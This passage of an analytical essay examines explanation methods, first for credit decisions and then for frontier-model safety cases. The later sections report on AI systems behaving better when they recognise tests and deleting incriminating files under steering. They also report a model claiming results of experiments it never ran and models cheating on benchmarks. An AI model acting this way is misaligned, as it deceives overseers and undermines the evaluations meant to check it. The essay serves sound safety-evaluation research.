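Krishna and colleagues made the comparison described in the first section, which found a median rank correlation below 0.5 among six attribution methods. Sarpong and Commey note that Krishna's team called this lack of agreement the disagreement problem. The team also asked data scientists how they resolve such disagreements, and found that many relied on ad hoc rules of thumb. For a lender, this could mean choosing whichever method gives the most convenient reasons. Sarpong and Commey also cite work showing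 that people can manipulate explanations while barely changing the model's predictions.

Choosing one method and keeping to it doesn't make the reasons stable. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when features are correlated, no ranking of their importance can have all three of these properties:

- It is faithful, which means that it puts one feature above another whenever the model relies on it more.
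- It is stable, which means that it stays the same when someone retrains the model with a different random seed.
- It is complete, which means that it ranks every pair of features without ties. (This is unrelated to the completeness of integrated gradients.)

The proof uses two features that carry much the same information. Some training runs produce a model that relies more on the first feature, and others produce a model that relies more on the second. A faithful ranking has to reverse the order of the two features between these models, but a stable ranking has to keep it the same. A ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it declares the features tied, and then it is no longer complete.

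Suppose low income and heavy debt nearly always occur together, and an applicant has a value of 5 for each. Model A deducts twice the income value and model B deducts twice the debt value, so both take off 10 points. With a baseline of zero, SHAP attributes the deduction to income alone in model A and to debt alone in model B. Almost every applicant gets the same score from both models, so accuracy tests would give the lender little reason to prefer one.

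Caraker and colleagues give income and the debt-to-income ratio as a realistic example of correlated features, with a typical absolute correlation of 0.7 to 0.85. They write that over 20 retrainings, each could rank above the other about half the time. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable attributions.

The size of the problem depends on the type of model. In gradient-boosted trees, each tree corrects the errors of the ones before it, so a feature that the first tree happens to use gets a head start. In the simplest version of their analysis, with a correlation of $\rho$, its importance exceeds that of an equally useful feature by a factor of

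$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

which is about 2.8 for a correlation of 0.8. Lasso regression, which drops inputs it doesn't need, can keep one feature and discard the other entirely. In random forests, where the trees are trained separately, the two features' importance evens out as the number of trees grows.

Caraker and colleagues overstate the problem for refusal letters when they conclude that a compliance report naming income as the main reason is a coin flip. Regulation B requires the letter to give the factors that the lender actually scored, and the lender used one particular model. If that was model A, "income" is the right reason, whatever model B would have done. The randomness is in which model the lender ended up with. The odds would also be even only if the two features were equally useful, but income and the debt-to-income ratio carry partly different information.

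The theorem does undermine claims that extend beyond the current model. A lender can't tell a regulator that income matters most in its lending if next month's retraining could put debt first. An applicant who raises their income on the lender's advice could also be assessed by a new model that deducts points only for debt.

Their remedy, called DASH, trains many models and averages the importance scores. If the true gap between two features is $\Delta$ and retraining makes the measured gap vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the number of models needed is

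$$M_{\min} = \left\lceil 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \right\rceil$$

For a gap one third the size of the noise, this gives 25 models. The constant is $1.645^2$, so with normally distributed noise the averaged ranking would still be reversed about 5% of the time. If the gap is zero, no number of models is enough, and DASH reports a tie.

An average over 25 models is a poor explanation of a refusal by one of them. For the applicant above, averaging the explanations of models A and B attributes 5 points to income and 5 to debt, which is true of neither model. A lender can avoid this mismatch by basing its decisions on the average of the models' scores. Interventional SHAP values for the averaged score are exactly the averages of the models' separate values, so the reasons would describe the model in use and change less from one retraining to the next. Running 25 models takes more computation,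 but the increase should be small for a single loan application.

### Protected traits that are not inputs

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders from discriminating by race, sex and several other traits. Removing a trait from a model's inputs doesn't guarantee that the model ignores it, because other inputs can reveal it. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for protected traits, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026).

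Input attribution can't detect this directly. If sex is not an input, it gets no SHAP value, however accurately the model infers it. An auditor might therefore find only career breaks and occupation on the SHAP list, while a probe reads the applicant's sex from a hidden layer. Both findings can be correct. Mechanism discovery could add a test of whether the model uses what the probe found:

1. Train a probe to predict the trait from a hidden layer, and another to predict it from the raw inputs. If both do equally well, the model may only be passing the information along.
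2. Take pairs of applicants with similar finances who differ in the trait.
3. Swap the part of the activation that carries the trait, and measure how the credit score changes.
4. Compare the result with swaps along random directions, and with the same analysis on copies of the model with random weights.

Even a large effect in the third step can be hard to interpret. Suppose a hidden unit encodes the length of an applicant's career breaks, which averages three years for women and one year for men. A probe could predict sex from this unit fairly well, and changing its value from 3 to 1 might raise the score by ten points. But the unit has the same value for a man and a woman with equal breaks, so the model is responding to career breaks. The case that the model had reconstructed sex would be stronger if the unit also depended on occupation and part-time work, and differed between men and women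 with equal breaks.

The legal consequences of such a finding have changed. Since 21 July 2026 (Husch Blackwell, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, 2026), Regulation B has stated that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability, which is liability for a neutral practice that unintentionally harms one group more than another. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations are challenging the change in court (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). Adopting neutral criteria as proxies for a protected trait still counts as intentional discrimination (Financial Services Perspectives, 2026).

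Under the new rule, intent matters more than unequal results. A hidden unit that tracks sex is evidence of what the model computes, but it can't show why the lender chose the model. It might become evidence of intent if the lender learned about the unit and kept using the model, though a court would have to decide that.

Caraker and colleagues also call SHAP-based audits for proxies unreliable, because retraining can move a suspected proxy up or down the ranking. As with refusal letters, an audit can be right about the model it examined, but the lender has to repeat it after every retraining. An audit of the model's internals has to be repeated too, since Eshuijs and colleagues found that the important heads changed from one trained film classifier to another.

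### First experiments inside a tabular model

Many models for tabular data have no hidden layers to patch. A scorecard is a sum, and a gradient-boosted model is a collection of yes-or-no splits that an auditor can read directly, though there may be thousands. Patching is more relevant to neural networks such as TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that takes a table of labelled examples together with a new row and predicts the row's missing label in one pass, without further training. If a lender used it, the input to each decision would include the records of past borrowers, so SHAP values for the applicant's own data would explain only part of the result.

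Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) describe *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* as the first causal analysis of such a model's internals. They used the version that predicts numbers, which has 18 layers, each with three attention heads for combining features. They tested it on two artificial tasks, $y = ab + c$ and the square of the sum of 50 inputs. The table gives the largest effect of removing a head, in standard deviations, and the layer (counted from zero) where it occurred.

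| Head | $ab + c$ | Square of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.015 (layer 13) | 0.023 (layer 15) |
| 1 | 0.016 (layer 12) | 0.035 (layer 17) |
| 2 | 0.076 (layer 0) | 0.074 (layer 16) |

Gupta and colleagues interpret this as one dominant head whose main layer shifts with the task. But heads with the same number in different layers normally have separate weights, so head 2 in layer 0 and head 2 in layer 16 are different parts of the model. With only three numbers available, the match could easily be a coincidence. Removing head 2 in layer 0 also had a large effect (0.066) on the second task, which is a more convincing sign of consistency.

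They also found that replacing all the activations at any layer with those from the clean run restored nearly 100% of the prediction, and took this as a sign that the information is widely distributed. But this would happen in any network of this kind, because everything after that layer then runs exactly as it did in the clean run.

Patching single heads was more informative but partly conflicted with ablation. On $ab + c$, copying in the clean output of any one of the three heads moved the prediction by a similar amount (0.196 to 0.228), but removing head 2 had about five times the effect of removing either of the others. On the second task, the largest effects of patching heads 1 and 2 moved the prediction away from the clean result. Head 0 in layer 0 focused its attention about as narrowly as head 2, but removing head 0 changed almost nothing. As with the X-ray models, an auditor can't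 infer a head's importance from its attention.

Gupta and colleagues then tried to steer the model by adding a fixed direction to its activations. A direction calculated from one set of rows brought almost no improvement on others. They suggest that TabPFN works out each task anew from the table it receives, so no fixed direction can steer it. If that holds more generally, an engineer who found a direction for sex in one table of borrowers could not rely on removing the same direction for the next table. However, the evidence so far comes from a single artificial task.

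These experiments are a long way from a credit audit. They used no real data and no yes-or-no decisions, and the version of TabPFN that makes such decisions has 24 layers instead of 18, so the results for particular heads don't carry over. A useful next step would be to test patching on two artificial loan tables in which sex is not an input but two other columns together reveal it. Past approvals would depend on sex in one table and only on finances in the other. If researchers could use patching to tell the two cases apart, there would be some reason to try it on a real lender's model.

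## Assessing a frontier model before release

A developer preparing to release a frontier model, one of the most capable language models of its time, has to make claims about millions of future conversations, whereas a refusal letter explains a single past decision. Some of those claims depend on why the model behaves as it does. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested one such claim by changing a model's internal features.

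### Where an explanation enters a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have written such arguments for decades. The writer starts from a claim about the use and breaks it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. Here is a fragment for an invented office assistant that can read and delete company files:

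1. In real offices, the assistant will almost never delete evidence of wrongdoing.
2. In 100 test scenarios that gave it a motive and an opportunity, it did so 0 times.
3. It behaves in real offices as it does in the tests.
4. In particular, its good behaviour in the tests doesn't depend on recognising them as tests.

The first line is the main claim, and the rest support it. The second line needs only a count, although 100 scenarios is a small number. A model that misbehaved 3% of the time would still pass all 100 about 5% of the time. The fourth line is about the cause of the good behaviour, which a count can't establish. An explanation of the model could support this line or give a reviewer a reason to reject it.

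Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) makes the general point that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it. The system cards Anthropic publishes with new models contain parts of a safety case, but not a complete one. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, updates the claims and core argument of an earlier risk report. It rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as low, up from very low, because of greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

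### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic gave it 100 honeypots, which are invented scenarios that offer a chance to do wrong without being caught. In one, the model works for a company and could delete incriminating files shortly before a compliance scan. The model took a misaligned action, such as deleting the files, in none of the 100. But in more than 80% of cases it also wrote that the situation looked like a test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes how the researchers checked whether recognising tests, which they call evaluation awareness, accounted for the good behaviour:

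1. They compared the final model with an early snapshot and looked for SAE features that had become more active on tests of misalignment. They picked four, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "fictional content and entities".
2. They added six more SAE features, some of which were active when the model said that it was being tested.
3. They calculated four further directions from pairs of prompts. One was the difference between the activations at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".
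4. They subtracted one direction at a time from the activations at every token while the model responded, and counted the misaligned actions.
5. They did the same with ten SAE features chosen at random.

With this kind of steering, for an activation $a$, a direction $v$ of length 1 and a chosen strength $c$, the model continues with

$$a' = a - c\,v$$

Steering against a direction $v$ subtracts a fixed amount of it, while ablation removes only as much as is there. If an activation has 2 units of $v$, ablation leaves 0, but steering with a strength of 5 leaves −3. Steering can therefore push the model past neutral, and it also changes activations at tokens where the direction was inactive.

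| Test | Responses that mentioned a test, no steering | Misaligned actions, no steering | Misaligned actions, most effective steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, all 14 directions made the model mention tests less often, but only some led to misaligned actions, mostly at rates of 1–5%. The highest rate was still below that of the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, which took misaligned actions in about 11% of the honeypots without steering. On research sabotage, Sonnet 4's rate was over 40%.

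The ten random features produced no misaligned actions, which counts against the idea that any strong push makes the model misbehave. But ten is a small sample. If a quarter of all features could cause misaligned actions, ten random ones would all fail to do so about 6% of the time. The control also doesn't fully cover the directions from pairs of prompts, because the researchers gave the random features the same size as the other SAE features but didn't scale the prompt directions to match. They also tuned the strength by hand to get the largest effects without making the responses incoherent.

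Steering could also have damaged the model's reasoning. In the compliance scan scenario, the steered model did its routine tasks and then deleted the files without discussing whether it should. Anthropic suggests that it may have taken every available action without considering the ethics, or that its reasoning had become somewhat worse. In one case from a longer test, the steered model trained a system on user data marked "do not use" and wrote that this violated the policy. It had still processed the rule correctly, which counts against simple damage in that case.

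Steering along a direction can change a model's behavior even though that direction may have little effect in ordinary runs. To check this, the researchers collected 1,000 unsteered responses from the early snapshot. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the activity of the four features from step 1 predicted misaligned actions better than chance, but only weakly, so the features explain at most a small part of the variation in those actions.

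Anthropic concludes that the model's good behaviour depends partly on evaluation awareness. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a forum review of interpretability research, goes further and describes the model as pretending to be safe to pass the audit, and the 8% as a more realistic rate of misalignment. The experiment doesn't support either statement. As Anthropic points out, recognising a test might remind the model of its ethical principles, without any deception. And 8–9% is the highest result from 14 directions at a strength chosen to produce large effects, so it is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in use.

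The result is a reason to doubt the fourth line of the invented safety case. The main claim could still be true, but a developer who cites the 0 out of 100 now also has to argue that the model would behave as well in situations that don't look like tests.

### Later system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* for the newer models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) includes another experiment that inhibits evaluation awareness. The researchers also steered Mythos 5 away from grader awareness, its internal representation of being graded, and this changed how the model communicated in coding tasks.

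For Mythos 5.1, released in September, the section on the model's internals describes a different method. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes the activation at one token in words. An investigator, itself a Claude model, looked for differences between these descriptions and what Mythos 5.1 had written. In one coding session, Mythos 5.1 could not run code but reported that one strategy "wins decisively" in its runs. At those tokens, the NLA described the model as inventing the result of an experiment it had never run.

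The transcript shows that the result was invented, since the session had no tools for running code. The NLA adds evidence that the activation carries this information, but it faces the same objection as the probe that could read $x+y$ from a network that never computed it. The activation may contain only the facts "no tools" and "claims to have run a test", and the NLA may draw the conclusion itself. Steering would be one way to test whether the model used the information, but the section on internals reports none.

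The same gap affects the November figures for Mythos 5.2. A judge model scored each audit transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness, and a score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings connected this awareness to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached that score, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The scoring rule requires a causal judgement about whether awareness shaped a choice, but the judge had only the readings and a transcript. cheema criticises the new card for giving little or no estimate of how much evaluation awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. I think this criticism is fair, since the Sonnet 4.5 experiment measured exactly that.

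### What input attribution could have added

Anthropic's account of the Sonnet 4.5 experiment includes no input attribution and mentions causal attribution only as future work. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports trying attribution graphs, which estimate how input tokens and internal features influence one another and the output. These graphs are closer to input attribution, but they also depend on features inside the network.

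An ordinary attribution method could have scored each sentence of a honeypot for its effect on the model's refusal. It would probably have given a high score to a sentence such as "deletions during the maintenance window are not logged". That score would be hard to interpret, because the sentence makes the deletion look wrong and also makes the whole scenario look like a test.

Suppose the sentence is present ($x=1$) or absent ($x=0$), and two internal units both copy $x$. Unit $w$ stands for "this is wrong" and unit $t$ for "this is a test". Three invented models combine them differently to get a score for refusing:

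| Model | Refusal score | IG score for the sentence | Refusal score after setting $t$ to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses because it is wrong | $2w$ | 2 | 2 |
| Refuses because it is a test | $2t$ | 2 | 0 |
| Refuses for both reasons | $w+t$ | 2 | 1 |

All three compute $2x$, so integrated gradients gives them the same attributions, as it did for the two networks that add three numbers. A safety reviewer cares a great deal about which model they have, and only the intervention distinguishes the three.

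Long responses also make attribution harder to interpret, because a language model writes one token at a time and everything it has written becomes part of the input for the next token. Before the model reaches the point where it could delete a file, it may already have written "I will not delete evidence". Attribution for the next token could correctly give most of the credit to that sentence without showing what in the original prompt led the model to write it. An analyst can avoid this by scoring the prompt's effect on the whole response, but then each score takes many runs.

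Attribution would still have helped show what makes a scenario look fake. The analyst could choose the model's first mention of a test as the output to explain, list the sentences with the highest attribution scores, rewrite them to be more realistic and run the scenario again. Anthropic concluded that developers need more realistic tests.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when they recognised a test. Hsu and Arnesen also changed the input directly. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed the success rate substantially, with the correct objective and an incorrect one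 moving it in opposite directions.

A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 had a different outcome. The prompt was a honeypot that tempted the model to take a shortcut, and the added sentence told it that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that the sentence cut the rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1 the rate barely moved, from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and it covers one sentence in one environment. The results don't contradict OpenAI's, since the models and tasks were different, but together they suggest that a developer has to measure the effect of evaluation awareness for each new model.

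### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort claims about a model's internals with the causal hierarchy of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It has three levels, and evidence from one level doesn't establish a claim at a higher one. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment contains a question at each:

- Association: do the chosen features tend to be more active in responses without misaligned actions? In the 1,000 unsteered responses they did, weakly.
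- Intervention: does subtracting a feature change how often the model takes misaligned actions? On the honeypots, some did.
- Counterfactual: in the scenario with the compliance scan, would the model have deleted the files if it had not recognised a test?

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. But researchers can run a network again on the same input, which they can't do with most things scientists study. Anthropic chose the most likely token at every step, so random sampling did not affect the comparison. In the second run, the model deleted the files when a particular direction was subtracted. This answers a counterfactual question about the direction, but the question about recognising a test remains open because it depends on whether the direction represents only that recognition.

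One reason for doubt is that the direction came from a pair of prompts, one about an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation" and one about an AI "having a conversation", while the scenario, as Anthropic notes, was not a conversation. The direction might also carry some ethical caution, in which case subtracting it would remove that caution too. Anthropic can't rule this out but thinks it unlikely, because the prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour.

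Joshi and colleagues would place these two readings in one equivalence class, a set of hypotheses that fit the available evidence equally well. Their example is a method that learns concepts from pairs of texts, which can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together in the pairs. Honeypots have the same problem because each is both tempting and artificial. A better set of prompts would also include realistic temptations and obviously artificial scenarios without temptations. A direction for test recognition should be active in every artificial scenario and inactive in every realistic one, whether or not there is a temptation.

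Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish causal relevance from causal role within the level of intervention. A part is causally relevant if changing it changes the behaviour, but this doesn't show what the part does, which is its causal role. Their example comes from zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts the birds' singing, but the singing recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing had disturbed other circuits downstream, so it exaggerated the region's own contribution. Steering at every token is also a sudden change, and the later layers have had no chance to adapt to it.

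### Five claims a safety case might make

The table applies these distinctions to claims that a developer might want to support with an explanation.

| Claim | What input attribution can support | What an internal intervention can support | What neither can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| This input influenced this output | Yes, if someone confirms it by editing the input | The route the influence took | Which meaning of the input mattered, if it has several |
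| The model never uses feature X | Only the opposite, by finding a use | Only the opposite, by finding a use | Non-use on inputs that nobody tested |
| This internal part causes the behaviour | Nothing directly | That changing the part changes the behaviour on the tested prompts | That the part is the only cause |
| The behaviour will persist on new inputs | Which changes of input to try | A prediction about new inputs | That the prediction will hold |
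| No other harmful mechanism exists | Almost nothing | That a search of known quality found none | That there is nothing to find |

The first claim is the easiest to test because it is a counterfactual about one input feature. Rerunning the model without that feature tests it. An exact, non-zero score from integrated gradients or interventional SHAP proves that the output depends on the feature somewhere between the baseline and the input. It doesn't prove that removing the feature alone would change this output, as the smoke detector example showed.

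The claim that a model never uses feature X means that no change to X, on any input, would affect the output. A single counterexample refutes this claim, but failing to find one doesn't prove it. Suppose a developer claims that an assistant gives the same medical advice whatever the patient's nationality, and editing the nationality in 300 prompts never changes the advice. If such edits changed the advice 1% of the time, there would still be a 5% chance of this result, and at that rate nationality would affect the advice in 10,000 of every million conversations. The calculation also assumes that the 300 prompts resemble real ones. Switching off a part of the model that represents nationality doesn't help much, because another part may take over and keep the advice the same. The developer also can't prove from the weights that nationality is unused, because in a large language model every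 token of the prompt is connected to the output.

Intervention is the right kind of evidence for the claim about an internal part, but the wording needs care because such claims often combine two levels of the hierarchy. Anthropic showed by intervention that subtracting a certain SAE feature increases misaligned actions. The feature's name, "fake or suspicious content", rests on association, because it comes from texts on which the feature is active. The experiment therefore strongly supports the claim that subtracting this feature changes the behaviour, but the claim that suspicion of fake content prevents misconduct also depends on the label being accurate. Nor does a successful intervention show that the developer has found the whole cause, since several different circuits can fit the same behaviour.

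A behaviour seen on one set of inputs may not persist on another. In Sonnet 4.5, the same steering had a clear effect on honeypots, a slight one on research sabotage and none on financial crimes. Fable 5.2 rarely cheated on the honeypots in the author's benchmark, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring method. Knowing the mechanism helps by producing testable predictions. For example, if recognising a test suppresses misconduct, more realistic honeypots should elicit more of it. Claims about the steps a model follows may also generalise better than claims about particular components. Hu and colleagues cite work in which the algorithm stayed fairly constant across training and model size while the components that implemented it changed.

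The last claim is the hardest to support with either kind of explanation. Attribution explains outputs that the model has produced, so it can't reveal a mechanism that no test has triggered. Interventions can reach a dormant mechanism only if someone knows where to look. Circuits can leave part of an effect unexplained, and SAEs can miss rare features. Joshi and colleagues compare the situation to two iron filings, one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, and an observer who has never tried a magnet has no reason to suspect a difference.

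A developer can make a weaker claim that is possible to support. Suppose a team plants harmful mechanisms in copies of the model, and its search finds 80% of them. If the team had put the chance of a real one at 10%, a search that finds nothing lowers it to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9} \approx 2\%$$

With a search that finds only 20% of the planted mechanisms, the chance would fall only to 8%. The calculation assumes that the search never gives a false alarm and that real mechanisms are as easy to find as planted ones, which may be optimistic. Even so, a report that nothing was found is more useful to a reviewer if it also states the share of planted mechanisms the method finds, such as four in five.

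### How much weight to give internal evidence

Barez and colleagues recommend using attribution for triage, which also seems right before a release, because a follow-up edit can correct a misleading score. Critics of saliency are right that a safety case shouldn't rely on a score alone. A reviewer who saw the sentence about the maintenance window highlighted would naturally conclude that the model had refused on ethical grounds, but the same sentence would be highlighted if it had refused because of the test.

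Mechanistic work also has critics, including some of the people who do it. Joshi and colleagues point to linear probes that predict a property accurately even though steering along the same direction has no reliable effect. They also cite a case where an ablation suppressed a behaviour on the test set but the circuit failed on different inputs. Supporters of pragmatic interpretability respond by giving up the aim of explaining the model and judging a method by whether it improves performance on a measurable task that stands in for the real goal. Joshi and colleagues accept that this has worked, for example in steering models to refuse requests. They argue, however, that people can use a precise causal claim, but not success on a stand-in task, to predict when a method will stop working.

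Supporters of mechanistic work argue that behavioural testing also has limits. Barez and colleagues write that behaviour-based safety measures are not robust to sophisticated failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. They also warn that a partial or mistaken understanding of a model can create false confidence, and they treat mechanistic interpretability as one method among many.

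The Sonnet 4.5 case fits that last view well. The model got a perfect score on the behavioural tests, but steering gave a reason to distrust that score. The tests alone could not have measured this reason, although the model's remarks about being tested were an obvious hint. Steering still couldn't supply the missing evidence about real use. Anthropic recommends making audits of a model's internals a standard part of testing before release. It also says that even a perfect understanding of how a model behaves in artificial tests would probably not be enough, and that developers need to observe it in realistic, high-stakes settings.

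### What an outside auditor can run

Most of this evidence comes from the developer. Whether anyone else can check it depends on the access that the developer grants.

| Method | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Editing prompts, LIME, SHAP | The ability to run the model many times |
| Comparing the output scores of two versions | The scores for possible next tokens from both versions |
| Gradients and integrated gradients | The weights, or an interface that returns gradients |
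| Patching, ablation and steering | Reading and changing activations during a run |
| SAE features and NLA descriptions | Activations, plus the trained second network |
| Comparison with random copies | The weights, and the computing power to repeat the analysis |

The second method lies between the extremes. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic used it to exaggerate what had changed since an earlier model, by adding the difference between their scores for each possible token:

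$$\text{amplified} = \text{new} + \alpha\,(\text{new} - \text{old})$$

If the new model gives a token a score of 3 and the old one gives it 2, then $\alpha=1$ raises the score to 4. With this amplification, the model mentioned tests more often and earlier in its responses. An auditor could repeat the experiment without reading activations, but would need access to both models' scores.

Recent evaluations by METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, show what access outside auditors get in practice. To assess how well Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, METR had ten business days of access through an interface that also showed the model's reasoning (METR, 2026). Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made a staff member available for an interview. METR again relied on interface access and information from Anthropic to evaluate Mythos 5.2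 (METR, 2026). METR wrote both summaries under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. METR had much more internal information for a separate assessment of how far AI has sped up Anthropic's research, so wider access is possible.

These evaluations measured capabilities, which an auditor can do without looking inside the model. The same access would be enough to test only a few claims about inputs. If the interface returns only text, the auditor has to run each prompt repeatedly to estimate how often the model behaves a certain way. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in cheating from 34% to 7%, the auditor needs about 30 runs with the added sentence and 30 without it. Detecting a fall from 57% to 53% takes about 2,400 runs with the sentence and 2,400 without it. A SHAP estimate for a long prompt would take 30,000 runs, assuming 1,000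 combinations of sentences and 30 runs for each.

An auditor with this access can't repeat the steering experiment. One compromise is for the auditor to specify the experiment and the developer to run it. The auditor would choose the prompts, the directions, the strength and a large set of random features in advance, and would receive every transcript. This would remove the hand-tuning that weakens the published result, without requiring the developer to hand over the weights. The auditor would still have to trust that the developer ran the experiment on the model it is about to release. The choice of snapshot matters because Anthropic's steering had a much larger effect on the early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 than on the final model, and its NLA readings for Mythos 5.1 also came from an early snapshot.
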